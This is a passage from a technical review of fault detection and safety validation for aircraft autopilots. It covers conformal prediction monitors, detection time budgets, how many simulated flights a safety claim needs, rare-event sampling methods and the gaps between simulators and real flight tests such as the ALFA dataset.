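The F-16 is slightly unstable by design, as Beirami and Islam point out, so errors in predicting its bare airframe can grow exponentially. The autopilot keeps the complete loop stable, so a prediction that simulates its corrections can stay accurate for longer than one that replays the recorded commands. Replaying the commands avoids having to predict the autopilot, but it lets small errors grow. Testing on the specific aircraft is needed to determine which effect is larger.

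A team could also run a one-step detector for jumps alongside a slower one for drift. Their combined false alarm rate is at most the sum of their separate rates, so if each raises a false alarm on 0.5 percent of fault-free flights, the pair does so on at most 1 percent.

### Forecasting a violation

A safety monitor forecasts whether the aircraft will exceed a limit, whatever the cause. The forecast needs a margin for error, and conformal prediction sets that margin without assuming that the errors follow a normal distribution or any other particular shape. The engineer makes the forecast on *K* calibration flights, records the error on each flight and sorts the errors from smallest to largest. The margin *C* is the error at position

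*p* = (*K* + 1)·(1 − *δ*), rounded up

where *δ* is the acceptable chance that the margin is too small. If the next flight comes from the same distribution as the calibration flights, its error is equally likely to take any of the *K* + 1 places in the ranking. It therefore exceeds *C* with a probability of at most *δ*. With 99 calibration flights and a *δ* of 5 percent, *C* is the 95th smallest error.

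In *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2023) used this method on the AeroBench F-16 during an automatic manoeuvre to avoid the ground. A neural network received the altitude readings from the first 2.3 seconds and forecast the altitude for the next 2 seconds (200 steps). The monitor had to determine, with a *δ* of 5 percent, whether the aircraft would stay above 750 metres. The team trained the network on 1,520 flights and calibrated the monitor on another 5,680. The starting conditions varied at random, but there were no faults.

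The direct version of the monitor calibrates one number per flight, the difference between the forecast and actual lowest height above the 750-metre floor. In 96 of 100 test flights, the forecast exceeded the actual value by no more than *C*. No flight that the monitor cleared went below the floor, but this would also be true of a monitor that never cleared a flight.

The indirect version puts a margin around the forecast at each of the 200 steps, so it also shows when the aircraft would get too low. All 200 margins have to hold together. Lindemann and colleagues ensure this with the union bound, under which the chance of at least one failure is at most the sum of the individual chances. Keeping the sum at 5 percent means each margin may fail on only 0.025 percent of flights. The formula for *p* then gives 5,680, so the margin at each step is the largest error in any calibration flight. This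 made the indirect version more cautious than the direct one.

*Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) scales the error at each step by the largest error at that step in a separate set of flights, then calibrates only the largest scaled error of each flight. This gives a margin for every step without dividing *δ* among the steps.

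In all these versions, the guarantee holds only on average over flights, so the 5 percent of failures could all occur in the steepest dives, where the forecast matters most.

### A quarter of a second's warning

*Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (Feldman, Harp and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor for test pilots who fly an aircraft before its characteristics are fully known. In the simulated manoeuvre, the pilot applies the rudder for one second in one direction, then one second in the other. The monitor has to warn the pilot 0.25 seconds before the sideways acceleration reaches 0.5 g. It uses the last three samples to predict the aircraft's motion, then checks whether the prediction is closer to earlier unsafe runs or to safe ones. The team tested it on a linear simulation with randomly varied aircraft parameters.

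Feldman and colleagues calibrated the alarm threshold on 50 unsafe runs, so the guarantee limits missed warnings but not false alarms. In the simulated tests, the miss rate stayed below the chosen limit. Calibrating on fault-free flights instead limits false alarms but not missed faults. Describing a detector only as "conformally calibrated" therefore doesn't specify which error rate is limited.

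A warning of 0.25 seconds also gives a pilot very little time to react. The PH-LAB's delays of 90 milliseconds in the rotation rates and 40 milliseconds in the elevator would leave 0.12 seconds, about half the time people need just to press a button when a light comes on.

### Six steps at 70 percent

The throttle filter that Beirami and Islam built for the F-16 uses a one-step airspeed prediction with 70 percent coverage and repeats it to look six steps ahead. Each step can therefore fail 30 percent of the time. By the union bound, the chance that at least one of the six fails is at most

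6 × 30% = 180%

With 70 percent coverage at each step, the union bound on the chance of at least one miss in six steps is 180 percent, so it gives no guarantee that all six intervals will hold. If misses were independent, all six would hold in 0.7⁶, or about 12 percent, of cases. If misses always occurred together, the figure would be 70 percent. To guarantee 70 percent over six steps with the union bound, the filter would need 95 percent coverage at each step.

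Even this calculation favors the filter. Beirami and Islam calibrated the interval on predictions that start from a measured airspeed, but from the second step on, the formula starts from its own previous output. They also calibrated it on flights in which the network alone controlled the throttle, whereas the filter changes the throttle settings. Calibrating the largest error over all six steps, on flights with the filter switched on, would fix both problems.

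Beirami and Islam describe their result as a strong probabilistic safety guarantee under changed conditions. Their evidence is that 19 of 20 flights met the requirement at the strongest stress level. The 70 percent coverage adds no guarantee to this evidence.

### Calibration without faults

Conformal prediction also requires the flights in use to resemble the calibration flights, a point Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023) emphasise in *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*. They add random noise to the altitude from one simulated F-16 flight, with a standard deviation of 3 feet for calibration and 3.5 feet for the test. The 2025 paper on distributionally robust verification repeats the example with a forecast five steps ahead and a target coverage of 80 percent. The small increase in noise made the ordinary direct method miss that target.

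Both papers address this by widening the margin by an amount that depends on how much the conditions have changed. The F-16 example measures this change by total variation, the largest difference between an event's probabilities under two distributions. The total variation was at most 0.142, so the robust method set the margin at roughly the 94th percentile of the calibration errors instead of the 80th, and it reached the target. No finite margin is enough if the total variation is as large as *δ*.

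Faults that are easy to detect exceed this limit. If a detector raises an alarm on 60 percent of flights with a weakened elevator and on 1 percent of fault-free flights, the alarm probabilities differ by 0.59, so the total variation between the two kinds of flight is at least 0.59. A forecast calibrated on fault-free flights with a *δ* of 5 percent then has no guarantee under this fault, unless the fault changes the forecast errors far less than the rest of the data.

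The limit on false alarms isn't affected, because it only concerns fault-free flights. It holds as long as the weather, manoeuvres and autopilot match the calibration data.

### The time budget

An alarm is useful for recovery only if it leaves enough time before the recovery deadline:

detection delay + decision + time for the recovery to take effect ≤ recovery deadline

In this example, again with invented numbers, the pitch-holding aircraft has a safe limit of 10 degrees. Its elevator jams and accelerates the nose downward at 2 degrees per second squared. The pilot can use another control to slow the rotation at the same rate. If this control takes effect *t* seconds after onset, the pitch error is already *t*² degrees, and it grows by another *t*² degrees before the rotation stops. The largest error is therefore 2*t*² degrees, which reaches the limit if *t* is about 2.2 seconds, so the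 recovery deadline is about 2.2 seconds after onset.

| | One-step prediction | 20-step prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Detection delay | 0.5 s | 0.9 s |
| Pilot's decision | 1.2 s | 1.2 s |
| Time for the other control to take effect | 0.3 s | 0.3 s |
| Total | 2.0 s | 2.4 s |
| Largest pitch error | 8° | 11.5° |

The second column assumes that the longer horizon adds its full length to the delay, as Danesh and Fern found it typically does. At 50 samples per second, the added 0.4 seconds are enough to exceed the safe limit.

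If the autopilot has no separate pitch-angle sensor, a gyroscope bias of 0.2 degrees per second takes 50 seconds to bring the nose to the same limit. That leaves far more time, so a detector could use a horizon of several seconds. The main difficulty is finding any evidence of the fault in the data.

It isn't always possible to detect a catastrophic fault in time, or to recover after detecting it, according to NASA's *Software Engineering Handbook*. For spaceflight systems, NASA also considers it highly desirable for performance to degrade predictably, which leaves time to detect a failure. If the pilot's decision alone takes longer than the time available to recover the aircraft, a better detector won't help the pilot. In that case, the autopilot has to tolerate the fault without an alarm, or a backup controller has to take over automatically.

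A tester can measure the recovery deadline directly in a simulator. The tester repeats the same faulty flight with the same random seed and starts the recovery a tenth of a second later each time, until the aircraft no longer recovers. The deadline depends on the flight condition as well as the fault, since an elevator that jams just after take-off leaves much less height for recovery than one that jams in cruise. The tester needs to repeat the measurement at different altitudes and speeds, and choose the prediction horizon to suit the shortest deadline at which an alarm could still help.

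## How many simulated flights a claim needs

An autopilot that completes 20 simulated flights without a failure may still fail in up to 14 percent of such flights. Lowering that limit to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 flights without a failure, and more if the flights resemble one another.

Papers in this field report three sample sizes that are easy to confuse. The number of test flights limits how precisely a team can estimate how often an autopilot fails or a detector misses a fault. The number of calibration flights limits how low a false alarm rate the team can guarantee. The third sample size is the number of draws, which are the possible next readings that some detectors generate at each time step. More draws can make the anomaly score less random, but they don't increase the number of test or calibration flights.

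### Draws from a predicted distribution

Danesh and Fern tested a detector with five networks. At each step, every network draws several possible next readings, and the anomaly score is the average distance between these draws and the actual reading. When the detector predicted one step ahead, four draws per network gave a lower AUROC than eight in all seven environments, and 32 or 128 draws gave no improvement over eight.

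Going from 8 to 128 draws cuts the random error of their average to a quarter. The score also varies in normal operation because the networks make mistakes and the simulated system behaves partly at random, and extra draws don't reduce either effect.

Adding networks helped more. The average AUROC across the environments rose from 0.82 with one network to 0.87 with five. Some of this gain may come from the extra draws, because one network with eight draws produces 8 predictions per step and five networks produce 40.

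Eight draws may not be enough for other detectors. Haider and colleagues' ensemble uses the smallest error among 1,000 draws, which keeps falling as more draws are added, so a team that changes the number of draws in such a detector has to set the alarm threshold again.

### Flights without a failure

Suppose an autopilot fails in a share *p* of all flights. The chance that *n* independent flights all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is large, a long clean record is unlikely, so the record rules out large values of *p*. The 95 percent upper limit is the value at which a clean record would have a chance of only 5 percent:

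(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For large *n* this is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Flights, all without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 299 | 1% |
| About 3,000 | 0.1% |
| About 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

The same limits apply to a detector that catches every fault in *n* faulty flights, with missed faults in place of failures.

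A single failure makes the test longer. To support a limit of 1 percent, a team needs 473 flights if one fails and 628 if two do. It also has to choose the number in advance. Suppose a team plans 299 flights, sees one failure and then adds 174 to reach 473. An autopilot that fails in 1 percent of flights would pass this two-stage test about 7.6 percent of the time, instead of the intended 5 percent. If the team retrains the network after a failure, it has to start the count again from zero.

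### One in a billion

The US Federal Aviation Administration's rule for transport aircraft, section 25.1309, requires catastrophic failure conditions to be "extremely improbable", which its guidance defines as a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour or less. Showing this through simulated flights alone would take about 3 billion hours without a catastrophic failure. The Cessna simulation of Wei and colleagues takes about 1.9 seconds to compute a 300-second flight. At that speed, one processor would need roughly 2,200 years.

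Manufacturers don't show compliance this way. They combine the failure rates of individual components in an analysis, and fault injection can supply one of the numbers:

catastrophes per hour = faults per hour × share of those faults that end in catastrophe

In an invented example, an elevator jams once in 10 million flight hours, and the autopilot is allowed to lose the aircraft in at most 1 percent of jams. If it landed safely in all 299 simulated flights with a jammed elevator, that would support the claim that it meets this limit. If the elevator jams once in 100,000 hours, the limit drops to 1 in 10,000 jams, and the test needs about 30,000 successful flights.

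Injecting the fault in every flight therefore requires far fewer runs, but the calculation needs a reliable fault rate from service records. The simulated jams must also occur at the same positions and in the same flight conditions as real ones. If half of all real jams happen during take-off and the tester jams the elevator only in cruise, the 299 flights support a claim only about jams in cruise.

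### Twenty flights in the throttle study

Beirami and Islam ran 20 simulated flights of their F-16 throttle controller at each stress level, both alone and with each of two filters. At the strongest level, the controller met the airspeed requirement in 12 of 20 flights alone, and in 15 and 19 with the filters. An exact binomial interval gives the range of true pass rates that fit each result. If the true rate were at the bottom of that range, the controller would have a 2.5 percent chance of passing at least that many flights, and if it were at the top, a 2.5 percent chance of passing that many or fewer.

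| Controller | Flights passed | 95% interval for the true pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 12 of 20 | 36% to 81% |
| With the rule-based filter | 15 of 20 | 51% to 91% |
| With the conformal filter | 19 of 20 | 75% to 99.9% |

Fisher's exact test can compare two of these results. The network alone failed 8 of its 20 flights, and the conformal filter failed 1 of 20. If the filter made no difference, the 9 failures would be split at random between the two sets of flights, and the probability of a split at least this uneven (the *p*-value) would be about 0.02. By the usual limit of 0.05, the conformal filter did better than the network alone.

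The conformal filter's lead over the rule-based filter is much less certain. The same test gives 0.18 for 19 passes against 15, so nearly one experiment in five would produce a gap this large between two equally good filters. The test gives 0.50 for the rule-based filter against the network alone. Beirami and Islam write that the conformal filter provides stronger robustness guarantees than the rule-based one, but these pass rates don't establish that. A strict correction for making all three comparisons would lower the limit to 0.017, which even the result of 0.02 narrowly misses.

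If the true pass rates are 95 and 75 percent, a team would need about 50 to 60 flights per controller for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Flying all the controllers through the same random disturbances can reduce this number, because the comparison then uses only the disturbances on which the controllers' results differ. Here, that would still not have been enough to establish a difference. In the most favourable case, the rule-based filter would also have failed on the one disturbance that the conformal filter failed, leaving four disturbances on which only the conformal filter passed and a *p*-value of 0.125.

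The scores of 100 percent are also uncertain. All three controllers passed all 20 flights that had no disturbances, but each could still fail up to about one in seven such flights.

### Why the effective number is smaller

The formulas above use the number of independent flights. Time steps within a flight are not independent, because an airspeed that is 2 percent too low at one step will still be close to 2 percent too low at the next. At ten steps per second, the 20 one-minute flights contain 12,000 time steps, and treating these as independent would wrongly lower the zero-failure limit from 14 percent to 0.025 percent.

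If two steps of the same flight have an average correlation of *ρ*, then *n* flights of *m* steps are worth about

*n*·*m* / (1 + (*m* − 1)·*ρ*)

independent steps. With 20 flights of 600 steps, a correlation of 0.1 leaves about 200 independent steps, and a correlation of 0.5 leaves about 40. When the claim concerns whole flights, such as whether the aircraft crashes, the number is 20 whatever the correlation.

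**Trained networks.** A thousand flights with one network show how that network behaves, which may be enough for a team about to install it. A claim about the training method needs several networks, because training is random and each run produces a different network. Only about a quarter of Dally and van Kampen's 27 training runs produced an accurate autopilot. If ten separately trained networks all pass a test, up to 26 percent of future networks could still fail it, according to the zero-failure formula. Beirami and Islam trained their network only once, so their study can't show how much their filter would help another network.

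Detectors vary in the same way. In *Use of Design of Experiments in Determining Neural Network Architectures*, Campbell, Grauer and Gregory trained detectors on flight data from NASA's T-2, a small-scale model of a jet airliner, to recognise when it was losing control. They trained one network for each of 84 combinations of four design choices, so if one combination does better than another, the reason may be the design or the random starting weights. It is safer to compare averages over many combinations, as with the two types of network layer they tested, each of which appears in 42 networks. They recommend repeating such studies to account for the randomness.

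**Shared recordings.** Flights also stop being independent evidence when parts of them enter the training data. Shulman (2026), in *Evaluation-Recording Contamination in Learned Nano-Quadrotor Dynamics*, measured this effect on real flights of a 27-gram quadrotor. The networks learned to predict the drone's motion from its current state and motor commands, as the dynamics models in many detectors do. Shulman trained one version on 16,000 short windows from flights not used for evaluation. For the second version, he replaced 4,000 of these with windows from the 26 evaluation recordings. He trained each version 20 times.

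With the recordings shared, the average error in predicted position after one second fell by 12.1 percent, from 0.299 to 0.262 metres. But the 95 percent interval for the change, −0.0735 to +0.0011 metres, included zero. Before the experiment, Shulman had decided to count the result as positive only if the error fell by at least 10 percent and the whole interval lay below zero, so he reports it as negative. The intervals after half a second and after two seconds did exclude zero, which makes a real effect plausible, but he hadn't chosen either as the main test.

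The test was also severe, because about 90 percent of the added windows overlapped stretches of flight that he then evaluated. Splitting windows at random may have a smaller or larger effect, depending on how many come from the evaluation flights.

In the audit, differences between recordings accounted for 95.9 percent of the variance of the average improvement, differences between training runs for 1.1 percent, and the combination of the two for the remaining 3.0 percent. Training an unlimited number of networks would therefore have reduced the standard error by only about 2 percent, while doubling the number of recordings would have reduced it by almost 30 percent. One unusual recording, in which the drone followed a mixture of sine waves, accounted for about 40 percent of the average improvement.

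Differences between training runs mattered far more for Dally and van Kampen's autopilots than for Shulman's prediction models. A team therefore can't know in advance whether to use its computing time to train more networks or simulate more flights. A small preliminary study with several of each would show whether results vary more between networks or between flights.

In a simulator, the remedy is to assign each whole flight to either training or testing before cutting it into windows. A faulty flight and its fault-free twin belong in the same set because they share gusts and sensor noise.

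Suppose a team flies 10,000 faulty flights without a failure, divided equally among the 200 combinations of ten fault types, five severities and four flight conditions. The upper limit on the failure rate for the whole mixture is 0.03 percent. Each combination has only 50 flights, so the limit for any one of them is 5.8 percent. If all 200 limits have to hold together with 95 percent confidence, each rises to about 15 percent. The 0.03 percent limit applies only to the equal mixture, and faults in service are unlikely to occur in equal shares.

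The number of runs also limits comparisons of detectors. Danesh and Fern used 1,000 test runs per anomaly in each environment, so a detector that caught an anomaly in every run would have a miss rate of at most 0.3 percent for it. With 20 runs per anomaly, as in Mittag and colleagues' first lunar-lander comparison, the upper limit would be 14 percent.

### How many calibration flights

To limit false alarms, the conformal rule puts the threshold at position (*n* + 1)·(1 − *d*), rounded up, among the sorted scores of *n* fault-free flights. The error level *d* is then the accepted share of such flights with a false alarm. The position can't be larger than *n*:

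(*n* + 1)·(1 − *d*) ≤ *n*, which gives *n* ≥ 1/*d* − 1

An error level of 5 percent requires at least 19 flights, 1 percent requires 99, and 0.1 percent requires 999. With fewer flights, the guarantee holds only if the threshold is infinite, and an infinite threshold never raises an alarm.

One of Fan and colleagues' examples has too few runs for the required guarantee, although they state that their method gives it with any number of samples. They simulated blood-glucose control with ten runs per region and used an error level of 5 percent. Their procedure keeps half the runs for calibration, so the rule requires the sixth smallest of five errors, which does not exist. Five calibration runs can support an error level no lower than 17 percent.

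With exactly 99 flights, the threshold is the highest score among them, so one flight determines it. The 1 percent guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets a team might have drawn. Some sets contain no difficult flight and give a threshold that is too low. The chance that the true false alarm rate exceeds *p* is (1 − *p*)⁹⁹, so about one team in 20 would end up with a rate above 3 percent. To be 95 percent sure that the rate is at most 1 percent, a team needs 299 calibration flights, the same number as for the failure rate of an autopilot.

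The number of calibration flights needed also depends on how long each flight is. Samy and Postlethwaite give a rate of one false alarm per 100 flight hours for existing aircraft systems. For one-hour flights, this is an error level of 1 percent and requires 99 calibration flights. For one-minute flights, it is 1 in 6,000 and requires 5,999. Both come to about 100 hours of fault-free flight.

The same minimum applies to missed alarms. Feldman and colleagues used 50 unsafe runs for their flight-test monitor, so the lowest miss rate the rule can guarantee is 1/51, or about 2 percent.

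Beirami and Islam calibrated the airspeed prediction on time steps, not whole flights. At their error level of 30 percent, the rule requires only three samples, so the amount of data wasn't the problem. But the steps within a flight are correlated, and a result calibrated on steps applies to a randomly chosen step. It doesn't limit the share of flights in which a prediction fails.

### Learning more from each flight

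Most random flights of a good autopilot are uneventful and add little information. Several methods concentrate on the flights that come closest to failure, but not all of them estimate the probability of failure.

| Method | What the team gets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random flights | Failure probability | Rare failures may never occur |
| Importance sampling | Failure probability | Too low if the sampling misses a way of failing |
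| Subset simulation | Failure probability | Errors accumulate from stage to stage |
| Surrogate model with a conformal bound | A guaranteed pass rate for a region of starting conditions | A poor model labels safe regions unsafe |
| Adaptive search | Examples of failures | Finding none proves little |
| Smallest noise that causes a failure | A noise level below which the aircraft stays safe | Proven for one state at a time |

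All the probabilities depend on the disturbances the tester put into the simulator. If those are too mild, even a precise estimate of the failure probability will be too low.

In **importance sampling**, the tester makes dangerous disturbances more common in simulation than in real flight, then gives each failure a smaller weight to compensate. The weight is the disturbance's real probability divided by its probability in the test. Suppose a large gyroscope error occurs in one flight in 1,000, and the tester includes it in half of 1,000 simulated flights. Each flight with the error has a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. If 100 of these flights fail and none of the others do, the estimated failure probability is 100 × 0.002/1,000, or 1 in 5,000. At the real rate, about one of the 1,000 flights would have had the error.

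Noise at every time step is much harder to handle, because a flight's weight is the product of the weights of all its steps. If each of 200 steps has a weight of 1.05, the flight's weight is about 17,000, and that one flight can dominate the estimate.

In *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) trained a neural network to choose the distribution of disturbances based on the aircraft's current state. They tested it on the F-16's automatic ground-collision avoidance system, which has a conventional controller. Every flight started at 578 feet with the nose 27 degrees down, and errors disturbed the attitude and rotation-rate readings for 200 steps. Using 10 million random flights, they estimated the failure probability at 6.59 in 100,000.

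| Method, with 50,000 flights per estimate | Average error of the estimate |
|---|---|
| Learned, state-dependent sampling | 9% |
| Random flights | 74% |
| Importance sampling by reinforcement learning | 94% |
| Importance sampling that ignores the aircraft's state | 113% |

Random sampling is probably a little more accurate than this table suggests. 50,000 random flights should produce 3.3 failures on average, and an estimate based on so few failures should have an average error of about 44 percent. The ten repetitions behind the 74 percent figure seem to have been unlucky. Random sampling would still need about 1.2 million flights to reach an average error of 9 percent, roughly 24 times as many as the learned method.

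Importance sampling can give misleading results. The estimates from the method based on reinforcement learning were on average 91 percent too low, which made the F-16 look about ten times safer than it was. If the altered disturbances rarely lead to one kind of crash, the estimate leaves out almost all crashes of that kind, and a team can't see the omission from the result alone. They can check for it by comparing the estimate with random flights at a higher noise level, where failures are common enough to count.

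The learned sampling also showed how the failures happen. The controller levels the wings before it pulls up, and the sampling increased the error in the measured roll angle just before the pull-up would have started. The wrong roll angle delays the pull-up until it is too late. An engineer could address this by, for example, having the controller start to pull up before the wings are completely level.

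**Subset simulation.** *Rare-Event Chance-Constrained Flight Control Optimization Using Surrogate-Based Subset Simulation* (2020) describes a method that treats a rare failure as a chain of more common events. For a ground collision, these could be descents below successively lower altitudes. If there are six stages, the last being the ground, and one in ten of the flights that reach each stage passes it, the failure probability is 0.1⁶, or one in a million.

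At each stage, the tester starts from the flights that came closest to failure and varies them slightly. With 1,000 flights per stage, the relative error of one stage's estimate is about 9.5 percent, and the error of the product of all six estimates is about 9.5% × √6, or 23 percent. Random sampling would need about 19 million flights for the same precision, instead of 6,000. In practice the gap is smaller, because flights that are variations of one another aren't independent.

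Romani de Oliveira and Musiak of Boeing combined a related technique with an optimisation algorithm to estimate extremely low accident probabilities for autonomous aircraft (*A Method for Estimating the Probability of Extremely Rare Accidents*, 2018). Their approach also identifies the intermediate events that lead to an accident.

A surrogate model is a fast approximation that predicts the outcome of a flight from its starting conditions. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) fits a surrogate to a small number of simulator runs, then applies importance sampling to the surrogate, where each run takes almost no computation. It demonstrates the method on a program that detects runways in camera images during an approach.

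Fan and colleagues use a surrogate model to predict the margin by which a flight meets its requirement. They calibrate a conformal bound on the model's error and label a whole region of starting conditions safe if the worst predicted margin, minus the bound, is positive. If the result is unclear, they split the region and run 100 new simulations in each part. They apply this method to the AeroBench F-16 with its conventional controller.

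In a test of a pull-up manoeuvre with deliberately altered controller gains, the method labelled 44 percent of the starting conditions safe and 56 percent unsafe. For ground-collision avoidance, it labelled 96 percent unsafe and didn't match the true pattern well. Safe and unsafe starting conditions alternate in a complicated way in that test. The surrogate smoothed over this pattern, and the method then labelled doubtful regions unsafe. This is safer than labelling unsafe conditions safe, but it could lead a team to redesign a controller that works.

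A "safe" label at the 95 percent level allows 5 percent of the flights in the region to fail. Lowering this to 1 in 10,000 would take at least 9,999 calibration flights for each region. So the method is useful for mapping where a controller works, but proving a very small failure probability still takes many flights.

An adaptive search algorithm uses the result of each flight to choose disturbances that should bring the next one closer to failure. Delecki and colleagues call this falsification and point out that it tends to settle on a single failure, such as the most likely or the most severe. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) instead trains a diffusion model, the type of network used to generate images, to produce many different disturbances that lead to failure.

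One failure is enough to prove that an autopilot can fail, and it gives engineers something to repair. But when a search algorithm picks flights to find failures, the share that fail does not estimate the failure rate in normal use. If 40 of 100 flights in the search crash, the crash probability in normal use could still be one in a million.

*Provable observation noise robustness for neural network control systems* (Krish, Mata and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for finding the smallest sensor errors that can make a learned controller fail. The method works for controllers that choose from a short list of actions, such as turning left or right. At each step, a verification program calculates the smallest sensor error that would change the chosen action, which produces a tree of possible flights. The algorithm always continues with the branch that needs the least noise, so the first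 failure it reaches is provably the one whose largest sensor error is smallest.

For a neural-network version of an aircraft collision-avoidance system, errors of 0.63 percent of each sensor's range were enough to cause a collision. The smallest error that causes a collision can be proven for only one collision state at a time. To find the state with the lowest such error, Krish and colleagues used Bayesian optimisation, which fits an approximate model to earlier results and uses it to choose the next state. This came close to the minimum after about 110 calculations, while random selection took more than 200. It didn't reliably find the exact minimum, so 0.63 percent isn't proven to be the smallest error across all states.

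Krish and colleagues also compared their method with three existing search algorithms on the task of balancing a pole on a cart. The smallest noise that could cause a failure was proven to be 1.6 percent of the sensor range. One algorithm found its first failure at 1.65 percent, but the other two found none until the noise reached 13.2 and 14.7 percent. A team that relied on either of those two would have overestimated the tolerable noise by a factor of eight or nine, so a search that finds no failure is weak evidence of safety.

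None of the failures found came from an error at a single time step. In the collision-avoidance system, most failures needed errors at more than three-quarters of the steps, so a test that injected only isolated spikes would probably have missed them.

The method would be hard to apply to a typical learned autopilot, because most autopilots can command any deflection, not just a few. Krish and colleagues took the sensor errors from a simplified formation-flying controller and replayed them on the original version, which uses continuous commands. The aircraft came closer together, but no trial ended in a collision.

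A noise threshold can provide an upper limit on the probability of failure. Suppose the threshold for a given starting state is five standard deviations of the sensor noise, and a flight has 200 steps with three sensors. Gaussian noise exceeds five standard deviations about 6 times in 10 million readings, so the chance that any of the 600 readings does is at most 1 in 2,900. The failure probability from that state can't be higher. This calculation needs no test flights, but it assumes Gaussian noise. A constant bias brings every reading closer to the threshold, and a single large spike exceeds it immediately.

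## What carries over to real aircraft

In both the simulations and the few real flights described here, a feedback controller can hide a faulty control surface, and a large, sudden sensor error is easy to detect. Error rates carry over much less reliably. A false alarm rate measured in a simulator depends on the noise, vibration and timing that the tester chose, and real aircraft can produce extreme readings far more often than the simulator does with those settings.

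### Where simulators and aircraft differ

Most differences make the simulated results look too good, for the autopilot, the detector or both.

| Difference | Autopilot's results | Detector's results |
|---|---|---|
| Aerodynamics outside the measured range | Too good if control surfaces keep working after a stall | Too good |
| Vibration missing from the simulator | Too good, especially at high gain | Too good |
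| Perfect timing | Too good | Too good |
| One fault at a time | Too good | Too good or too bad |
| Independent Gaussian noise | Slightly too good | Much too good |

If the simulated elevator stays fully effective beyond the stall, the autopilot can recover from attitudes that would be unrecoverable in a real aircraft. When a detector is trained and tested in the same simulator, both sets of flights obey the same equations, so errors in the aerodynamic data don't appear in its residuals. On a real aircraft, those errors add to the residual of every healthy flight. De Silva and colleagues also warn that neural networks tend to be unreliable outside their training conditions, and a serious fault can take an aircraft outside those conditions.

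A rigid simulated aircraft doesn't vibrate, so tests on it can't show the problems vibration would cause for an autopilot that reacts sharply to small changes in its readings, or for a detector with a tight alarm threshold. Unless a filter removes vibration before sampling, a detector can also misclassify it as sensor drift. At 50 samples per second, for example, a 49.8-hertz vibration completes almost a full cycle between samples, so the readings swing slowly, at 0.2 hertz.

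Many simulators deliver all readings at the same instant, but real sensors report at different rates and with varying delays. If the pitch rate is changing by 20 degrees per second squared, a reading that arrives 20 milliseconds late is wrong by 0.4 degrees per second, which is 11 times the noise of the PH-LAB's gyroscopes. The detector needs a higher threshold to allow for this error, and the delay reduces the autopilot's phase margin.

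A second fault can disable the control surface that the autopilot needs to compensate for the first. Its effect on a detector is harder to predict, because it may make the data look more abnormal or corrupt the healthy sensor that the detector uses for comparison.

Noise that persists from one reading to the next pushes the aircraft further than white noise does. Extreme values mainly affect the anomaly detector, because a single one can exceed its threshold. A tester can make the simulated noise larger to be safe, but stronger white noise is a poor substitute for simulating vibration or delay.

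### Twenty-two flights with a small aeroplane

In 2019, Keipour and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University tested a detector on a real fixed-wing aircraft with a 2-metre wingspan. They modified its conventional autopilot software so that they could make an actuator fail during autonomous flight. The failure ended when the flight mode changed, so a safety pilot could take control at any time.

The team made 22 flights, 17 with a failure and five without. The eight failure types were a complete loss of engine power; an elevator stuck at zero; the left, right or both ailerons stuck at zero; a rudder stuck to the left or right; and ailerons and rudder stuck at zero together.

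The detector needs no training before take-off. It predicts the aircraft's roll and pitch response from a weighted sum of recent responses and commands, and adjusts the weights after every sample. It raises an alarm when the prediction error exceeds 4.5 times its usual standard deviation. The weights need at least eight seconds to settle. Keipour and colleagues warn that the method may miss gradual faults, probably because the weights adapt to them.

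| Failure | Flights | Average detection delay | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine | 7 | 2.28 s | 3.37 s |
| Ailerons | 4 | 3.31 s | 5.6 s |
| Rudder | 3 | 0.21 s | 0.25 s |
| Elevator | 2 | 0.36 s | 0.36 s |
| Ailerons and rudder | 1 | 3.48 s | 3.48 s |
| None | 5 | – | – |

A rudder stuck to one side pushes the aircraft off course immediately, but an aileron stuck at zero has little effect until the autopilot commands a roll. This probably explains why the detector took about 15 times as long to detect the stuck aileron.

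The detector found 15 of the 17 failures, a recall of 88 percent. It also raised two false alarms, so 15 of its 17 alarms were correct, a precision of 88 percent. One false alarm came on a faulty flight before the failure had begun, and the other must have come on one of the five fault-free flights.

With only 17 failures, the exact binomial interval for the true recall runs from 64 to 98 percent. The detector found all seven engine failures, but its long-run miss rate for engine failures could still be as high as 35 percent. The two flights with elevator failures show almost nothing except that detection is possible.

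Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, depends on how often faults occur, and the team introduced one in 17 of 22 flights. Suppose a fault occurs in one flight in 10,000, and the detector finds 88 percent of faults but raises a false alarm on one healthy flight in five. Only about one alarm in 2,300 would then be correct. The true false alarm rate could be much lower, since the test included only five healthy flights and its result is compatible with any rate from 0.5 to 72 percent.

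So the flights show that a simple detector can find sudden actuator failures within seconds on a real aircraft, with real wind, vibration and timing. They can't show that its false alarm rate is low enough for routine use. They also involved no sensor faults, no elevator stuck away from zero and no learned autopilot.

### Newer detectors on the same data

The team later added more flights and published them as a dataset called *ALFA* (2019), which contains 47 flights totaling about 79 minutes. The accompanying paper lists sensor faults and gradual errors as gaps. According to *UAV-SEAD* (2026), which introduces a newer dataset, ALFA is the most commonly used collection of drone anomalies.

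Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TGTV*, report some of the highest scores on this data. Their detector combines networks that detect patterns over time with one that learns how the sensors relate to each other. It scores each four-second window by its prediction and reconstruction errors. They used the 46 flights with known labels and held out whole flights for testing. The detector found 90 percent of the faulty windows, with an F1 of 0.920.

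They also report the AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision over all possible thresholds. A perfect detector scores 1, and a detector that guesses at random scores about the fraction of windows that are faulty. TGTV scored 0.976, barely above the 0.972 of LightGBM, a standard algorithm that combines many decision trees.

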